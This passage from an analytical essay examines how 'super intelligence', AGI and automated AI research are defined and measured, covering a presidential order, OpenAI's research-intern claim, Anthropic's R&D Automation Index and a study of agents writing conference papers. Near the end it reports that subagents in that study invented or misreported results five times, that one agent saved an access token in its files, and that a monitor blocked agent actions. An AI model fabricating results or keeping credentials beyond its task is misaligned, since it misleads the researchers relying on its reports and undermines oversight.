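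The order's full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't compare the system with humans or set a minimum level of ability, so it probably covers a spam filter or a program that recommends films.

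This meaning is temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a permanent definition for Congress to enact. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the legal definition of AI. Business Today reported on September 30 that the administration had yet to define the term, but only the permanent definition was missing.

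His task was awkward because the order asks for a definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems, which simpler programs such as spam filters lack. If the new definition replaced the old one and excluded these programs, laws that now cover them might no longer apply to them. If it included them, "Super Intelligence" would still mean any AI.

No permanent definition had become public by early December. The proposal was due on November 28, but Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether it must be made public, so Kratsios may have submitted one privately. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

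On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory", as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Lawyers doubt that the SEC can do this. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency cannot force companies to use particular wording, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. If the SEC did make the term mandatory, a listed company might have to tell investors that its spam filters use superintelligence.

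### One word for very different machines

In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) describes Trump as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The term still has its older meaning, and the uses described so far cover very different ranges of machines.

| Source | What the word covers | Does it include AI on sale in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
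| Keep the Future Human | AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity in every domain | No |
| Suleyman, on humanist superintelligence | Very advanced AI under human control, usually for one domain | Perhaps, in a few domains |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Arguably |
| Trump's order | Everything that federal law calls AI | Yes |

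MeriTalk reports that the White House also used the new term, "super intelligence," for America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about government services. The site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. So the government applies the term to a tool for routine questions, such as how to renew a passport. The petition's signatories presumably don't have such a tool in mind when they call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

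Lawyers can handle this kind of confusion fairly easily, because a statute usually defines its own terms. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, the bill's definition would apply to its prohibition regardless of how federal agencies used the term on their websites. Companies would face some inconvenience, however. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns that federal language may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules, most of which still refer to AI.

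The effect on public debate could be more serious. The petition would keep the prohibition in place until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence, and the obvious way to measure support is an opinion poll. If people learn to call chatbots "super intelligence", many could tell a pollster that they approve of it without having considered a machine that outperforms all humans. According to Hindustan Times, the new name is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. If the name has that effect, polls could show more support for superintelligence even if nobody has changed their mind about the kind of machine that worries the signatories.

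The confusion could also lead to the opposite mistake. An official could argue that fears about super intelligence were exaggerated because it is already in wide use and has caused no catastrophe. Those premises would be true under the order's definition, but they would not be evidence about machines far above the human level.

### For and against broad wording

Broad definitions have advantages in law. Congress wrote its definition of AI before ChatGPT existed, and the definition still covers ChatGPT because it doesn't depend on a particular technique or test score. Narrow definitions can become outdated within months. In spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. If lawmakers had then defined superintelligence as a score of 99% on that test, GPT-6 Astra would have met the definition in September with one harness but not with another.

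Broad wording is also harder to evade. If a law applied only to systems above the 99th percentile in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, a developer could avoid it by keeping a system at the 98th percentile in one of them. Under a broader definition, a regulator could judge the system by what it does and disregard the one-point shortfall.

But a regulator with that much freedom also decides what the law means. Depending on the regulator's attitude to AI, "a broad range of tasks" could be read to cover an ordinary chatbot or to exclude every existing machine. Developers would not know in advance when they had to stop, and those accused of going too far would have no agreed test to rely on. This is tolerable if the definition decides only who must file a report, but much harder to accept if someone could go to prison for 20 years.

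A law can combine a broad purpose with a precise trigger. The bill's pause does this with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Developers can calculate how many operations a system will need before training begins, and the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. The adjustment is necessary because computing power is only a rough guide to ability. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result each year, a system that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take half the threshold in three years, and the pause would no longer cover it unless the department had lowered the threshold.

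Computing power also doesn't show which abilities a system has, so a computing threshold is better for deciding which systems to test than which to ban. Evaluators can inform decisions about bans by testing for particular dangers, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither the threshold nor these tests require an agreed definition of superintelligence.

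## Automated AI research as a goal defined by tasks

AI companies can also set goals without defining AGI or superintelligence, by naming the work a machine should do. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do this with AI research, the work that produces their own models. AI research matters to them partly because a system that did enough of it could bring about recursive self-improvement. Their approach resembles Nilsson's, but he wanted to measure machines on every kind of paid job rather than just one.

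### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, in October 2025 Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" for a system that does well-defined research tasks while people direct it, including some that should take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal.

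This definition names the work, gives a rough length for the tasks and allows people to direct the system, three points that the charter's definition of AGI leaves open. But OpenAI doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how good its results must be or how much direction it may need.

Most of the evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work that day. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as time spent on a successful one.

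Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Fewer people asked for help in an internal technical support channel, and one support team stopped holding office hours.

The most direct evidence is the success rate on tasks that researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results, grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour group.

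Interventions make OpenAI's claim weaker than it sounds, though they don't contradict it, since an intern works under direction. A four- to eight-hour task takes a person at most one working day, whereas the definition mentions tasks of a few days. If just under half of one-day tasks succeed without help, and a three-day task is like three of them in a row, then fewer than one in eight three-day tasks would succeed without help. Counting interventions also gives a one-line clarification the same weight as a researcher finding an error that the agent had missed for hours.

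A stronger test would give agents and skilled researchers the same three-day tasks and have graders assess the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include such a comparison.

### The researcher planned for 2028

OpenAI says its next target is an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It sets a deadline of March 2028 but does not specify the task length, the success rate or which humans to compare the system with. It also drops the words "well-defined", so the system may have to decide what to investigate.

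OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). A lab is a much higher standard than a researcher. OpenAI could say it had built the automated researcher it promised whether its system did the work of one competent scientist or of five hundred. Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement seems to be OpenAI's "new AGI". The remark fits the 2028 target fairly well, but it is unfair to the intern goal, which has some content.

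A planner should also treat March 2028 as an intention and not as a forecast, because OpenAI might abandon the date for good reasons. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the intern, Pachocki published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it will slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough.

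### Anthropic's index

Anthropic measures a share of work instead of setting a threshold. Its *When AI builds itself* explains why the company looks beyond public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But even a perfect score would not show how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

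In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index. The index uses levels from the research group Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels and gives Anthropic's results for August.

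| Level | How people and AI divide the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human involved | None |

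The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26%. It can't keep growing like that, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. A model might mistake an agent's confident progress report for finished work, or favour work that resembles its own. Agents may also write more detailed records than people do, which would make their contribution look larger. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the records themselves.

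Even if the ratings are accurate, the agents' share of research can rise without agents taking over any work from people. Suppose people do 100 units of research and agents do none. Agents then begin to lead 35 units of extra work, such as minor experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Their share is now 35 out of 135, or 26%, although people do as much as before. If the index weights each task by how much of it gets done, some of the increase in the index could come from extra work like this.

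Work records are probably better evidence than the staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report. In a review of that report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. But outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes such releases as patchy and existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could repeat the ratings independently.

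OpenAI and Anthropic both used Epoch AI's list, but for different purposes, so their figures can't be compared. OpenAI sorted agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of it. Anthropic rated how independently Claude works.

### Two unpublished research questions

Outside researchers have tested AI agents on whole research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One is about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other is about detecting when the data given to a model have changed in character. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised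 chips and the web. They had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors graded it.

The authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistical problems, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The contrast between engineering and ideas is less surprising, because Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, had interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

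The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but gave them up after small, weak experiments. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected its drafts, it narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, except that this agent used up its money in just over two days.

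These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks under direction, while these agents had an open question and nobody to tell them to return to a promising idea. With that direction, they might have written a much better paper. The study is more relevant to the 2028 target, because an automated researcher would have to judge for itself which ideas to return to.

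Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of the team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are so low that bad luck with reviewers is unlikely to explain them.

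A more serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. The original researchers spent months on their questions, so the study doesn't show that a skilled researcher would have passed in six days. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so the result may already be out of date. Evaluators can repeat the test with new models and new unpublished papers, which makes it a promising way to judge the 2028 target.

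### The case against AGI as a research goal

OpenAI still describes its mission in terms of AGI, but some researchers want the field to give up that goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. A shared word can hide disagreement about what people are trying to build. A vague goal makes claims hard to refute, so researchers can interpret almost any result as progress. A definition can also make a social choice look like a technical one, as when OpenAI measures machines by the economic value of their work. Another trap is relying on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.

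Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. The history of the AGI label most strongly supports the first recommendation, since OpenAI and Microsoft eventually dropped AGI from their contract. But being specific doesn't make a goal worthwhile. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn about goals that people adopt because of incentives or luck, and an AI company has an obvious incentive to automate AI research whether or not the public would choose that first. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is more humane than AGI but no easier to measure.

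Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think a goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that definitions of AGI fail at least one of these conditions. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans cannot do. They therefore suggest measuring how quickly systems learn. They also argue that with limited resources a specialist will beat a generalist, so tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should go to separate AIs.

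Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment that illustrates the advantage of measuring learning. Researchers at Epoch AI had several leading models play a complex board game and keep notes on what they had learned. An ordinary benchmark would have shown that the models played badly, but not that they had failed to improve after 30 attempts.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence is hardly a narrower goal than AGI, though. "Any task humans can do" covers more than the charter's "most economically valuable work", and the comparison is still with humans. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range count as useful, and leave that to others. The speed of learning also depends on what a system already knows. For example, a chess program will learn a variant of chess faster than a program that has no training in chess. Evaluators would have to choose the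 tasks and control for earlier training.

Their case for specialists also fits AI research poorly. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to read papers, write code, manage computers, interpret data and explain their results. They failed mainly at judging what was worth doing. A machine that did all of this well would be fairly general, even if its developers called it a specialist.

### Abilities that the tasks don't name

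A system can gain dangerous abilities that are not part of its developers' goal. On August 7, a month before announcing its research intern, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The definition of the intern doesn't include hacking, but a system that is good at finding faults in computer infrastructure and running code for hours has some of the skills an attacker needs.

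This is a good reason to test for more than the chosen tasks, but it is a weaker reason to keep AGI as the goal, because OpenAI's safety framework already covers cyber abilities separately. Separate danger tests only cover dangers that someone has already thought of. A broad profile, such as the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose, could show an unexpected rise in an ability that no one had listed. Developers can use such a profile for evaluation without making a general level of ability their goal.

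Some writers who favour task-based measures also keep a general one. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* rates systems by how much they accelerate AI research labour, so a "3x AI" speeds it up threefold. It has a separate level for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, works at least twice as fast, and costs within a factor of five of what they do. That level marks when human cognitive labour becomes obsolete, which a measure of AI research alone might miss.

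A distant task goal can also draw attention away from what happens before anyone reaches it. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. If AI did 26% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would finish ten times as fast, although people would still do a tenth of the work. Real gains would be smaller, since experiments take time and computing power. Even so, a company that waits for AL5 before strengthening its safeguards could act far too late.

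The share of work a system completes also does not show how it behaved while doing that work. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A grader who saw only the finished papers from the NeurIPS experiment would not have known that one agent saved an access token in its project files, or that subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent caught all five cases.

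### What a complete research target would need

For evaluation, the main benefit is that measurement can help settle disagreements about the research intern. Someone who doubts OpenAI's claim can ask for the success rate on three-day tasks, and OpenAI could measure it. By contrast, no single number would have settled whether Brockman was right when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

Defining the goal by tasks helps planning in a similar way. A research manager who knows that agents can handle the engineering but choose poor directions can assign people to choose the directions. A manager who knows only that the agents are "human-level AI" would not know how to divide the work. The manager would still need to know the cost, which the definition of the intern omits. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days,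 that is more than $150,000, enough in many places to hire another researcher for a year.

OpenAI could make its 2028 target about as clear as the intern target, or clearer, by adapting the NeurIPS experiment. For instance, it could promise that on 50 unpublished research questions, expert graders will accept the system's papers at least as often as those of skilled researchers given the same amount of time. It would also have to state a maximum cost and how often supervisors may intervene. The test would be expensive and would cover only questions that someone else had chosen. Researchers also have to decide which questions deserve a lab's time, and it may take years to find out whether a system chose well.
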